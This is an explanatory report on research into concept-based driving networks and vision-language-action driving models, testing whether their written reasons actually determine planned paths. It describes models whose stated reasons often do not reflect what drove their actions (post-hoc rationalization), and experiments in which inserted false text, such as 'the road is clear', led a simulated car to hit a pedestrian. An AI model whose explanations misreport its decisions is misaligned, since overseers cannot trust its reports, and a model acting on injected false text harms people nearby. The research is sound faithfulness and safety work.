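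total effect = direct effect + Σ (effect through each route) + remainder

where the remainder covers interactions between routes. In a concept layer the routes are the concepts, and the direct effect is zero because nothing goes around them.

In the racing task, exactly one of the concepts "straight", "left" and "right" is present in each frame. To compare straight driving with left turns, Rountree and colleagues proceed as follows:

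1. Collect test frames labelled "straight" in set A and frames labelled "left" in set B. The concept "right" is absent from both.
2. For a given test frame, pick similar frames from A and from B, judging similarity by the frozen network's own features.
3. Mix their concept values. "Straight" and "left" move together as a pair, so that the mixture never has both present or both absent, while "right" moves separately.
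4. Feed the mixture to the output layer. Switch one group from its A value to its B value, keep the other fixed, and record how far the output moves.
5. Average over many frames, matches and orders of switching.

With g as the output layer and G as the group that switches, the effect is

IE_G = average of [g(G from B, rest fixed) − g(G from A, rest fixed)]

The size of each concept's effect, divided by the total, gives its share:

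ρ_j = ‖IE_j‖ / Σ_k ‖IE_k‖

Adding up ρ_j over the concepts that are present gives their share of the total effect on the output. Suppose one concept is present and two are absent. If the present concept moved the output by 0.8 and the absent ones by 0.1 each, its share would be 80%. If all three moved it by 0.4 each, its share would be 33%.

In this task, the switched pair always includes the present concept, so the effect attributed to that concept also includes the effect of the one that replaces it. Counting effects this way should usually favour the present concept.

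CW-Net still did badly on the racing task, a simple video game called CarRacing that is seen from above. The recordings, expert actions and concept labels came from the CW-Net group's own release. CW-Net named the concept correctly 90.0% of the time, but the concept that was present accounted for only 33.1% of the effect, about what an even split among three concepts would give. When the track changed from straight to a left turn, the value for "right" typically mattered about as much as the values for "straight" and "left".

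The other test used a flight simulator in which one aircraft follows another. Two of four concepts are present at any time, because the following aircraft's nose points either ahead of the leading aircraft or behind it, and the aircraft is either climbing or diving. CW-Net identified the nose direction correctly 91.2% of the time and climbing or diving 98.2% of the time. The two concepts present accounted for 50.0% of the effect, again the share expected if the effect were spread evenly across all the concepts.

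### How CCW-Net shifts the effect to present concepts

Rountree and colleagues built an alternative, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), which also adds a concept layer to a frozen network. It represents each concept as a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single value. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears in that scene. An attention stage combines the vectors into the output. This stage has no constant offsets before the final step, so a vector of length zero adds nothing of its own to the result.

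CCW-Net trains with additional losses. In the formulas below, M is the full set of concept vectors, 0 is the same set with every vector set to zero, and Δ_j is the change in output when concept j alone goes from zero to its actual value.

The necessity loss concerns absent concepts. A separate model generates the vector that an absent concept would have if it were present, and training penalizes any change that this vector causes:

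g(M with absent concept j switched on) − g(M) = 0

The sufficiency loss asks the present concepts to reproduce the expert's action Y without help from the absent ones:

g(0) + Σ Δ_j over present concepts = Y

The independence loss asks the separate contributions to add up, so that the effect of one concept does not depend on the others:

g(M) − g(0) = Σ Δ_j over all concepts

A further, optional loss stops one present concept from doing the work of all the rest.

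The necessity loss may make it harder for an engineer to correct the plan by switching on a concept that the classifier missed, such as a cyclist. It trains the output layer to ignore a concept that comes on against the label. The paper does not report whether such corrections still work.

The main results, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Task and design | Error against the expert | Share carried by present concepts |
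|---|---|---|
| Racing, CW-Net | 0.0015 | 33.1% |
| Racing, CCW-Net without the added losses | 0.0419 | 87.5% |
| Racing, CCW-Net | 0.0419 | 89.8% |
| Aircraft, CW-Net | 0.122 | 50.0% |
| Aircraft, CCW-Net without the added losses | 0.124 | 88.1% |
| Aircraft, CCW-Net | 0.125 | 94.5% |

Most of the gain came from the architecture. Changing the architecture without adding the losses produced 54.4 of the 56.7 percentage points between CW-Net and CCW-Net in racing, and 38.1 of the 44.5 in aircraft control. Adding the losses to CW-Net's own architecture achieved little, with shares of 37.2% in racing and 51.7% in aircraft control, and made it much worse at imitating the expert.

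A different test on bird pictures, in which the researchers set each concept to "absent" in turn, gave a similar result. The concepts present in a picture accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net, compared with 41.6% in an older type of model designed by Koh and colleagues. Even 41.6% is well above the 6% that an even spread would have given, because on average only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a picture.

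The architecture's protection can also fail. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo, a concept that should have no influence, to the aircraft task. In CCW-Net without the added losses, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, although the model flew as accurately as before and still named the real concepts correctly. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, which is still well above zero.

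### How much this counts against CW-Net

In the racing task, CCW-Net explained its decisions better than CW-Net but copied the expert less accurately. Its mean squared error was 28 times CW-Net's. Its commands were typically off by about 0.20 (the square root of that error), compared with 0.04 for CW-Net, on controls such as a steering value that runs from −1 to 1. Both could complete the track, as far as the researchers could tell by watching. The word "straight" does not specify a steering angle, and CW-Net could copy the expert's fine corrections because the values of absent concepts supplied the missing detail. One would therefore expect a larger error from CCW-Net, which closes this leak.

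A larger version of CCW-Net weakens this objection. With 16 numbers per concept instead of one, the racing error fell to 0.0025, and the present concept still accounted for 75.3% of the effect. In aircraft control, where the main version already used 16 numbers per concept, CCW-Net imitated the expert nearly as well as CW-Net did.

Longer vectors bring back the original worry, because a concept's vector can carry information that its name doesn't describe, and the measured share cannot detect this. The swap test detects decisions that pass through absent concepts, but it counts everything a present concept carries toward that concept's share. If the invented racing car encoded its steering in the last decimals of "straight", the present concept's share would be 100%. In the aircraft task, "climb" gets credit when its vector alters the output as the pursuit changes, even though the aircraft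 is climbing in both scenes. The vector's direction might describe how steep the climb is, which would fit the name, or it might equally describe the pursuit. Someone who saw only "climb, 97%" could not tell which.

The swap test may also penalize the use of absent concepts too heavily, because a low value can be a legitimate reason for a decision. A planner should drive more cautiously when "close to cyclist" is at 20% than at 1%, even if the concept is labeled "absent" both times. The test would count that caution as an effect of an absent concept. It does not penalize absence itself, since a value that is the same in both matched scenes has no measured effect. In the Motional tests, the cyclist value below 1% alerted the safety driver.

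CCW-Net would cause trouble on a real road where none of its listed concepts applied. Its output is a constant when all its vectors are zero, so a bend and a straight would get nearly the same command. This never matters in the racing game, where one concept is always present. The paper assumes that the concept list covers the main factors behind the output, which is far easier to achieve with three concepts in a game than in city traffic.

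Rountree and colleagues did not test the Motional planner. It chooses among candidate trajectories, uses different concepts and was trained on far more data, so the 33.1% figure does not apply to it. The result does undermine the general argument that if decisions pass through concepts and those concepts are accurately named, the decisions must depend on the concepts as named. CW-Net met both conditions in the simulators, but its output still depended heavily on concepts that were absent. The swap test works on any model that computes its output from concept values, so Motional could run a version of it on recorded drives if the recordings contain enough matched scenes with reliable labels.

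Reliable labels matter a great deal. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the training labels wrong, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in a wider version of the aircraft model, and from 75.3% to 61.8% in racing. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.4% to 96.2% for the pursuit concepts and from 93.4% to 92.3% in racing. The models also imitated the expert as well as before, so an engineer who checked only those two scores would have missed the change. Removing labels did much less damage than making them wrong. With correct labels on only 10% of the data, the share was 93.3% in the aircraft model and 77.9% in racing, so a developer with a limited budget would probably do better to label fewer scenes carefully.

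## Driving models that write a reason before they steer

The designers of a concept layer have to decide in advance which reasons a planner can have. A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes its reasons in ordinary sentences before it plans, so those reasons can include a toll gate or a badly parked truck that nobody listed beforehand. NVIDIA promotes its Alpamayo models partly on these written reasons, and its *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) describes Alpamayo as explaining its decisions "to enable transparency and safety auditing".

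An auditor would want to know whether the car would have driven differently if the model had written a different reason. Since late 2025, several groups have tested this by changing the text while keeping the camera images the same. In most of the models tested, the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. The newer Alpamayo 1.5 seems to respond more to the meaning, but two groups reached opposite conclusions about that model.

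### How the text reaches the trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) sets out the order in which the model works:

images → ego history → reason → trajectory

Each item depends on everything to its left. The reason is one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. The language model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trajectory is a list of 64 positions and headings, a tenth of a second apart.

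VLAs differ in how they pass the words from the language model to the planner. AutoVLA's vocabulary includes action tokens, each representing a piece of vehicle motion. After writing its reason, the model continues the text with action tokens that form the path. It generates them the same way it generated the words, with the whole reason as input.

The Alpamayo models use a planner separate from the language model. As the language model reads and writes tokens, it stores a set of numbers for each one in a key-value cache. The planner starts from random noise and refines it into a smooth path over several steps, using the cache and the visual features. Alibaba's Qwen-Drive-1.0 also pairs a language model with a separate component that generates trajectories (TechNode, 2026).

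ORION has the narrowest connection between its written reasoning and its path. Its language model first answers three questions by describing the scene, listing the important objects and recommending an action. In a fourth pass, it condenses the camera data and all three answers into a planning token, a single list of numbers from which the planner generates the path. The planner never receives the words, so they can affect the path only by changing that list. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes ORION as aligning its reasoning with its actions so that both can be trained together.

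All of these designs keep a direct route from the cameras to the path, which Foutter and colleagues call a residual channel. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 130 methods, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may describe a scene correctly and still output a poor trajectory. They call the main risk post-hoc rationalization.

### Editing a model's own reason

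In October 2026 Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested four VLAs by rewriting the models' reasons. Their study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, covers AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They left out OmniDrive because its planner does not receive the reasoning.

For each scene they ran the model as usual and kept its reason and its path. They then edited the reason, gave it back to the model in place of the original, and had the model plan again with the same images, ego history and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

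- **Delete** removes the reason.
- **Filler** replaces it with an equally long string of dots and line breaks.
- **Swap** inserts the decision sentence from a different scene.
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision.
- **Rewrite** has a second language model write a different decision. In one example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became a nudge to the right, with the truck now on the left.

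A planner might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, the researchers also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reason and subtracted the change that this caused. For an edit T in a scene s, the effect is

Δ_T(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self)

Here a_self is the path the model planned from its own reason, a_T and a_paraphrase are the paths it planned from the edited and paraphrased versions, and D is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

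To judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, the group also blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved each model's path. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM data set and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives, and ran most tests with three random seeds. The table gives each average effect as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras, and the last column gives that change in metres.

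| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Rewrite | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 3.28 m |

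AutoVLA's path depends on having some text before the action tokens, but much less on what that text means. Deleting the reason moved the path about a fifth to a quarter as much as blanking the cameras did, while replacing the decision with one from an unrelated scene hardly moved it. ORION shows the same pattern more weakly. Rewriting its decision moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing it did, which is why the figure is negative.

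Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewrites but barely to negations or swaps. All three give the model a decision that differs from its own, so a planner that used the meaning of the text should respond to each of them. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to all three, and a rewrite moved the end of its path 2.09 metres further than a paraphrase did.

Yet deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the planned path barely more than paraphrasing it did. A false reason had a large effect, so the planner does use the text. But the small effect of deletion suggests that in ordinary driving the text mostly repeats what the planner already has from the cameras and the ego history.

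The formula is weak because D measures distance but not direction. A model given "nudge right" can score as high by moving left or speeding up as by moving right. The percentages also don't show how much of the decision came from words and how much from images. A figure of 19.5% means only that the rewrite moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, and a model would never encounter blanked cameras on the road.

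### Erasing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues also tested the models by editing the images. They looked for scenes in which the model's reason mentioned one removable object, such as a stopped truck. They used an image-editing model to remove the object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every frame and camera view that showed it. Then they ran the VLA again from the start to get a new reason and a new path. After discarding poor edits, they had 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not run this test on ORION.

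None of the new reasons mentioned the erased object. This is good evidence that the models write about what the cameras show rather than just repeating common phrases.

But the path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 originally wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the edited images, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned nearly the same path as before. The researchers give examples of such failures but no overall rate, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

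One likely contributor is the ego history, which was left unchanged. If the car had already begun to slow for the truck before planning, its recent speeds would still show the slowing after the truck was removed from the images. A planner that mostly continues its recent motion would keep slowing, while the language model, given images of a clear road, would write something else.

### Agreement between words and path

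The group also checked how often the unedited reason matched the unedited path. For every scene in which a model's reason specified going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's paths matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is about the rate expected by chance.

This reverses the ranking from the editing test. AutoVLA's reasons agree well with its path, although their meaning has little influence on it. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons does affect its path, but the reasons often appear to contradict the path. AutoVLA's input includes a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can copy it into the reason and follow it in the path, so the two will match even if the reason has no effect on the planner.

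The low figure for the Alpamayo models may also be partly due to how it was measured. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) similarly point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that an ordinary curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They had people judge 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, produced in a simulator built from real drives. The annotators rejected 50 of the reasons as unreliable, mostly for citing something that the images did not support. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. These pairs include reasons about slowing down and keeping distance, which may be easier to match than left or right, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Still, a mismatch in about one pair in four is a high rate when an investigator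 might treat the stated reason as a record of the car's intended manoeuvre.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found an even sharper difference between whether a model's reasons agree with its driving and whether they influence it. They ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Three language models labelled each reason as a call to speed up, hold speed or slow down, and the researchers compared these labels with the planner's target speed.

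ORION's text matched its path in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the hazard and how far away it was. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match rate fell as low as 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute much of Alpamayo's mismatch near hazards to timing. The car tended to brake early and was already crawling while the text still called for slowing down, so the text and the path could both be sensible but a few seconds apart.

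The researchers then replaced ORION's text. When the new text described a pedestrian blocking the lane and included an instruction to slow down and stop, ORION planned to travel 0.19 metres further over the next three seconds. A false report of a red light added 0.22 metres. When the researchers let the simulated car drive with the pedestrian text in place at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

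One text that ORION had written itself did make it slow down, shortening the three-second path by 0.43 metres on average. When the group shuffled the words into nonsense, the path shortened by 0.42 metres. When they replaced the text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, it shortened by 0.82 metres, and with 150 repetitions in each answer it shortened by 3.7 metres. The text affects ORION's planner, but the effect has little to do with what the text means. The words change the numbers in the planning token, and the planner's response to those numbers is hard to predict from reading the text.

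This result is stronger than the KAIST group's result for ORION because Nguyen and colleagues measured direction. ORION's training data came from CARLA, so an unfamiliar test environment doesn't weaken the result either. Judged only on whether its words and speed agreed, ORION would have seemed the most faithful of the three.

### Two verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

For Alpamayo 1.5, the same Uber study found a clear influence of meaning. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found none.

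CausalDriveBench mainly tests whether driving models understand cause and effect. It has 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths for the altered scenes. Across 13 models, the researchers found almost no correlation between answering the questions well and planning accurate paths in the original scenes (r = −0.1). Because this result compares different models, it can't show whether any one model's words influence its path. A model could follow its reasoning closely and still reason poorly or steer badly.

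A smaller experiment in the same paper directly tests the link between the model's reason and the planned path. Chembu and colleagues took a nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others: a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, a light turning red with a call for emergency braking, and separate calls for aggressive acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the planner used the text, the five paths should have diverged.

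Alpamayo 1.5's paths were almost identical across different reasons, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the ego history, or both. The reason also had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, as long as it had the images. Without them, its paths began to spread, and they spread further when the ego history was hidden too. The researchers concluded that Alpamayo's planner uses vision and ego history but never the reason.

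Nguyen and colleagues inserted text into Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty city street with a green light. An instruction to stop for a stationary car in its lane shortened the planned travel over the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These averages come from seven random seeds with 38 planning steps each. The group found the same pattern on a suburban street.

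The KAIST study makes a third test of the same model. Their conditions compare as follows:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events in Alpamayo's native format | One nuScenes scene | Simulated streets in CARLA |
| Inserted text | Edited versions of the model's own reason | Five contradictory reasons | Stock sentences in the model's own style |
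| What they measured | Distance between paths, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Spread of the paths on a plot, judged by eye | Change in distance ahead, and distance driven |
| Result | 14.5 to 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras | No visible effect | 0.35 to 0.39 m less in two seconds for stop sentences |

Part of the disagreement could be due to the size of the effect. A car at 8 metres per second that brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, stops in two seconds and covers 8 metres instead of 16. When Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo to stop, its path was about 0.4 metres shorter, roughly a twentieth of that 8-metre difference. Such a change would be easy to miss on a plot of a path tens of metres long. Someone looking for five distinct curves would therefore report no effect, even if averaging hundreds of measurements would show a highly significant one.

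Small changes to each plan also add up once the car drives on its own plans. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the false sentence about a stationary car at every step, the simulated car had fallen 2.1 metres behind its normal progress after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 and 20.1 metres after 5.9. This is probably because each slightly shorter plan slows the car a little, and the next plan starts from that lower speed. The test on the nuScenes scene covered only single plans, so it could not have shown this build-up.

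The simulator probably exaggerates the effect. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and the researchers warn that its vision may work less well on CARLA's graphics, which would make it rely more on the text. They therefore treat their figures as upper limits. But unfamiliar graphics can't be the whole explanation, because the KAIST group found a clear effect on NVIDIA's own recordings.

The strangest part of the CausalDriveBench result is that the paths did not spread even in the run with no images and no ego history, where the inserted text should have been almost the only information left about the scene. Alpamayo's planner may ignore text in that scene, or the replacement text may never have reached the planner. The planner reads numbers from the key-value cache, so changing the visible words has no effect unless the model also recomputes the cache. Chembu and colleagues do not describe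 a check for this.

Nguyen and colleagues put the model's own reason through the same replacement procedure and confirmed that the cache and the path came out identical. The consistent effects of the other sentences show that inserted text reaches the planner. The identical result alone would not prove this, since a procedure that did nothing would also produce it.

The written reason probably has some influence on Alpamayo 1.5's planner, although its influence on any single plan is modest. Two groups found an influence using different methods and many scenes, while the one contrary result comes from a single scene judged by eye.

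Even a modest influence can be dangerous. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time without the sentence, but with it the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The sentence had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, apparently because the car was too obvious for the text to override.

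The model's own mistaken reasons can also affect how it drives. On the suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced these reasons with the sentence telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. The original reasons were a good explanation of why the car had stopped, even though they described the road incorrectly.

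Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right direction, but its two-second paths changed by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues credit Alpamayo 1.5's larger response to extra reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement between reason and path. The KAIST group describes this training as the only difference between the two models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

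### Training models without the reasoning text

Before anyone had edited the reasons that these VLAs write, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore asked in *More Than Meets the Eye?* whether models needed to reason at all. They built about 50,000 driving examples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives released by Motional. For each example, GPT-4.1 wrote a chain of reasoning from the labelled contents of the scene and the path the human driver had taken. The researchers then trained several copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each with some of the information missing.

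| What the model had | Score on recorded drives | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text about the car's motion and route, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, but no text about motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The scores are for planning three seconds ahead. Removing the reasoning or the cameras did not worsen them, but removing the data on the car's own motion and route made them far worse. Song and colleagues proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that training leaves the reasoning as a by-product and the plan comes mostly from shortcuts in the text about the car's motion. In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues also report that such models rely heavily on history while appearing to plan well.

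The model in the row without images scored 92.9, so the scores hardly depend on what is on the road, and a good reason about a pedestrian has little chance of raising them. The result therefore reflects three-second planning on these recordings as much as it reflects reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 paper reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that output only trajectories. But *NoRD* describes a VLA that performs competitively after training on less than 60% of the usual data, with no reasoning examples.

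Comparing separately trained models also can't establish whether a particular model uses the text it writes. A model that learned to reason might rely on its reasoning even if one that never learned to reaches the same score by other means. Manalu and colleagues make this objection and present their own edits as the missing test, but the current version of the Singapore paper includes such a test. The researchers took the model trained with reasoning, replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it go on to generate the path. It scored 92.4 on recorded drives and 92.2 in simulation, almost the same as before.

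Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention while it generated the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the text about the car's motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They take this as a sign that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The figures don't support such a strong reading, since a fifth of the attention is substantial, and in the middle layers the reasoning received more than the motion and route text (21% against 18%). As with Kim and Canny's attention maps, only an intervention can show what the path depended on.

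For their most convincing evidence, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right, and kept the images and current state the same. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre, even though in every sample the researchers inspected it had first written a correct argument for the original direction.

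In a related test, they added a small false sideways velocity, a tenth of the car's speed, to the text describing its motion. The end of the path moved 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as it would have if the model had just followed the false velocity. Some response is reasonable, because a planner should use the car's speed and heading, but an overreaction this large suggests that the model had learned a fragile pattern. GPT-4o, which had no special training for driving, also overreacted to the change, with an average shift of 2.55 metres.

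### What an unchanged path leaves open

Suppose researchers replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" and the car still plans to stop. They have learned that this edit, in this scene, with the pedestrian still in view, did not change the path. It is tempting to conclude that the model's planner ignores its text, but a simple invented planner shows why that doesn't follow:

braking = the larger of P and R

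Suppose a planner brakes if the images show a pedestrian in the way or if the language model's text gives a reason to stop. With a pedestrian in view, the planner still brakes when the text is changed from "stop" to "clear". On an empty road, changing the text from "clear" to "stop" makes it brake. Someone who tried only the first edit would find that the text had no influence, even though the planner would brake for every pedestrian the language model wrongly reported.

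In CARLA, text could slow Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty street but could not make it drive into a stopped car. OpenREAD's text affected its planned path only after the researchers hid the images. In both models the text can affect the path, but whether it does depends on what other information the planner has. A fair test therefore needs text edits that call for more caution and edits that call for less, in scenes with clear images and scenes with ambiguous ones.

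An unchanged path also doesn't prove that the original reason was wrong, because the text and the path may have a common cause. If the model's hidden units register a pedestrian, they can lead the language model to write "pedestrian" and separately lead the planner to brake. Editing the word afterwards would not change the path, just as bending a speedometer's needle does not slow the car. The original word can still indicate why the car braked, as long as the word and the braking both depend on the same hidden units.

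A strong correlation between a model's stated reason and its path can also come from a common cause. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the reason changed as when it stayed the same. The new reasons may have moved the path, or the disturbances may have been large enough to change both the reason and the path, even with no link between the two. Either way, the correlation could still be useful as a warning sign.

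The common-cause defence has to be tested. Written reasoning is a good guide to the path only if whatever changes the path also changes the reasoning, as a speedometer needle must move with the speed. In the Singapore experiment, mirroring the car's motion history changed the path but not the reasoning. At least in those scenes, the reasoning came from what the cameras showed, while the path came largely from how the car had been moving. An engineer who read the text would have been wrong about both the manoeuvre and the reason for it.

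For the commercial-scale models, the KAIST group came closest to such a test. It removed objects, changing a possible common cause of the reason and the path, and had the model write and plan again. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would change the hidden units that represent the pedestrian and check whether the word and the braking disappear together. If both disappeared, the reason would be a fair report of something the planner depended on, even though the words themselves did not affect the path.

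A path that changes in response to a false reason shows that the planner can use text, but the model's original reason may still have added nothing to what it already had from the images. Alpamayo 1.5's response to deletion suggests this. Similarly, in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzles, editing a written step made the language model seem to have relied on it more than it had.

A stronger influence of the text on the planner is not always desirable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a planner that follows its text closely will also follow the text's mistakes, as in the collisions with the pedestrian near the kerb. ORION's planner avoided that danger because it did not respond to the meaning of the words, but for the same reason the words explain its actions poorly. The researchers suggest catching false reasons before they reach the planner, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions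 that affect safety.

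## Four attempts to tie the stated reason to the plan

When researchers rewrote the reasons that driving models had given, most of the models still planned nearly the same path. Tang and colleagues suggest that this happens because going straight from images to a path is easier to learn than going through a written reason, so a model scored only on its path during training tends not to use its own text. Four papers from 2026 try to make the path depend on the text, through the reasons the model learns from, the rewards it gets in training, a check while it drives, or a separate reasoner that can veto its paths.

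### Reasons taken from a planner's log

Most training sets contain reasons that people or language models wrote after looking at a drive. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its reasons from three rule-based planners, which are programs that choose a path by explicit steps. PDM-Closed generates candidate trajectories, rejects those that fail its safety checks, scores the rest and picks the best. IDM keeps a safe gap behind the car ahead, and IDM-MOBIL adds rules for changing lanes.

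While a planner p drives in simulation, the researchers record its internal state:

(y_t, z_t) = p(x_t)

r_t = A(z_t)

Here x_t is the input at time t, y_t is the trajectory, and z_t is the log of constraints, candidates, safety checks and scores that led to the trajectory. From this log, A produces a text, r_t, that covers the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. The VLA, built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, learns to generate r_t and then y_t from camera images and the car's recent motion.

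In one training example, the car approaches a red light at 4.3 metres per second. According to the text, the light is 11.6 metres away and a safe stop needs 12.9 metres, so the planner brakes gently. It repeats this calculation every half second until the car has stopped. This explanation is faithful for the rule-based planner, because the program did compare those two distances and used the result to set the braking.

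Gao and colleagues trained the VLA with no reasons, with concise reasons that give the planner's decision at each step, and with detailed reasons that also describe how the planner reached that decision. The target trajectories were the same in all three cases.

| Cameras | Reasons | Average error over 3 s | Trajectories over the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.47 m | 8.30% |
| Three | Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% |
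| Three | Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% |
| Eight | None | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Eight | Concise | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Eight | Detailed | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The reasons clearly helped. But the errors are distances from the rule-based planner's path, so they measure how well the VLA copies that planner in simulation, not how well it would drive in traffic.

The choice of planner also mattered. A three-camera VLA that learned only from IDM-MOBIL, which handles many turns and junctions badly, had an average error of 3.60 metres. The researchers therefore matched each type of scene to the planner that drove it best.

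### Does copying a faithful record make a model faithful?

The log explains the rule-based planner's path because the same computation produced both. The VLA performs a different computation and could learn to produce its text and path separately.

The red-light example shows how. The VLA's input includes the car's recent motion, and the car is already slowing by 1.05 metres per second every second. If it just kept slowing at that rate, it would stop after

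4.34² / (2 × 1.05) ≈ 9.0 metres

The target path ends after 10.6 metres, so a model could get close to it by continuing the car's recent motion, and mention a red light only because the camera shows one.

But the text could also help the model plan the path. The detailed version gives the car's speed after every half-second step, and multiplying each speed by half a second gives the distance to the next point on the path almost exactly. The model could calculate how far to travel from its own text, without using the images again. A sentence such as "nudge left for the truck" contains far too little information for that.

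This makes the model a good candidate for text edits like those in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. An engineer could halve the speeds in the text, leave the images unchanged and see whether the path gets shorter. Gao and colleagues report no such test. They describe the reasoning as coupled to the motion "by construction", which is true of the rule-based planner but unproven for the VLA.

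Experiments on small language models suggest that correct training records are not enough to tie the stated reason to the plan. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained the step-by-step log of A*, a standard search program, followed by the path it found, much like the set-up of Gao and colleagues. Although every training log was correct, the models often wrote an invalid log and then a correct path. The researchers also trained models on logs swapped between mazes, so that each log was unrelated to its maze. These models did about as well as the others, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

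Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found a similar split in artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. In more than half of these cases, the steps passed every check of form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. If driving models behave the same way, their reasons will be least reliable in unusual situations, where an investigator is most likely to need them.

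Swapped records did more harm in mathematics than in the mazes. Models trained on them still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but on longer problems they did barely better than a program that always answers zero. The content of the records evidently matters for some tasks and not for others.

Neither study measures faithfulness directly. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may do useful reasoning internally even when the steps it writes are invalid. But both studies show that valid training records and good answers do not guarantee that the text describes how the model got its answer.

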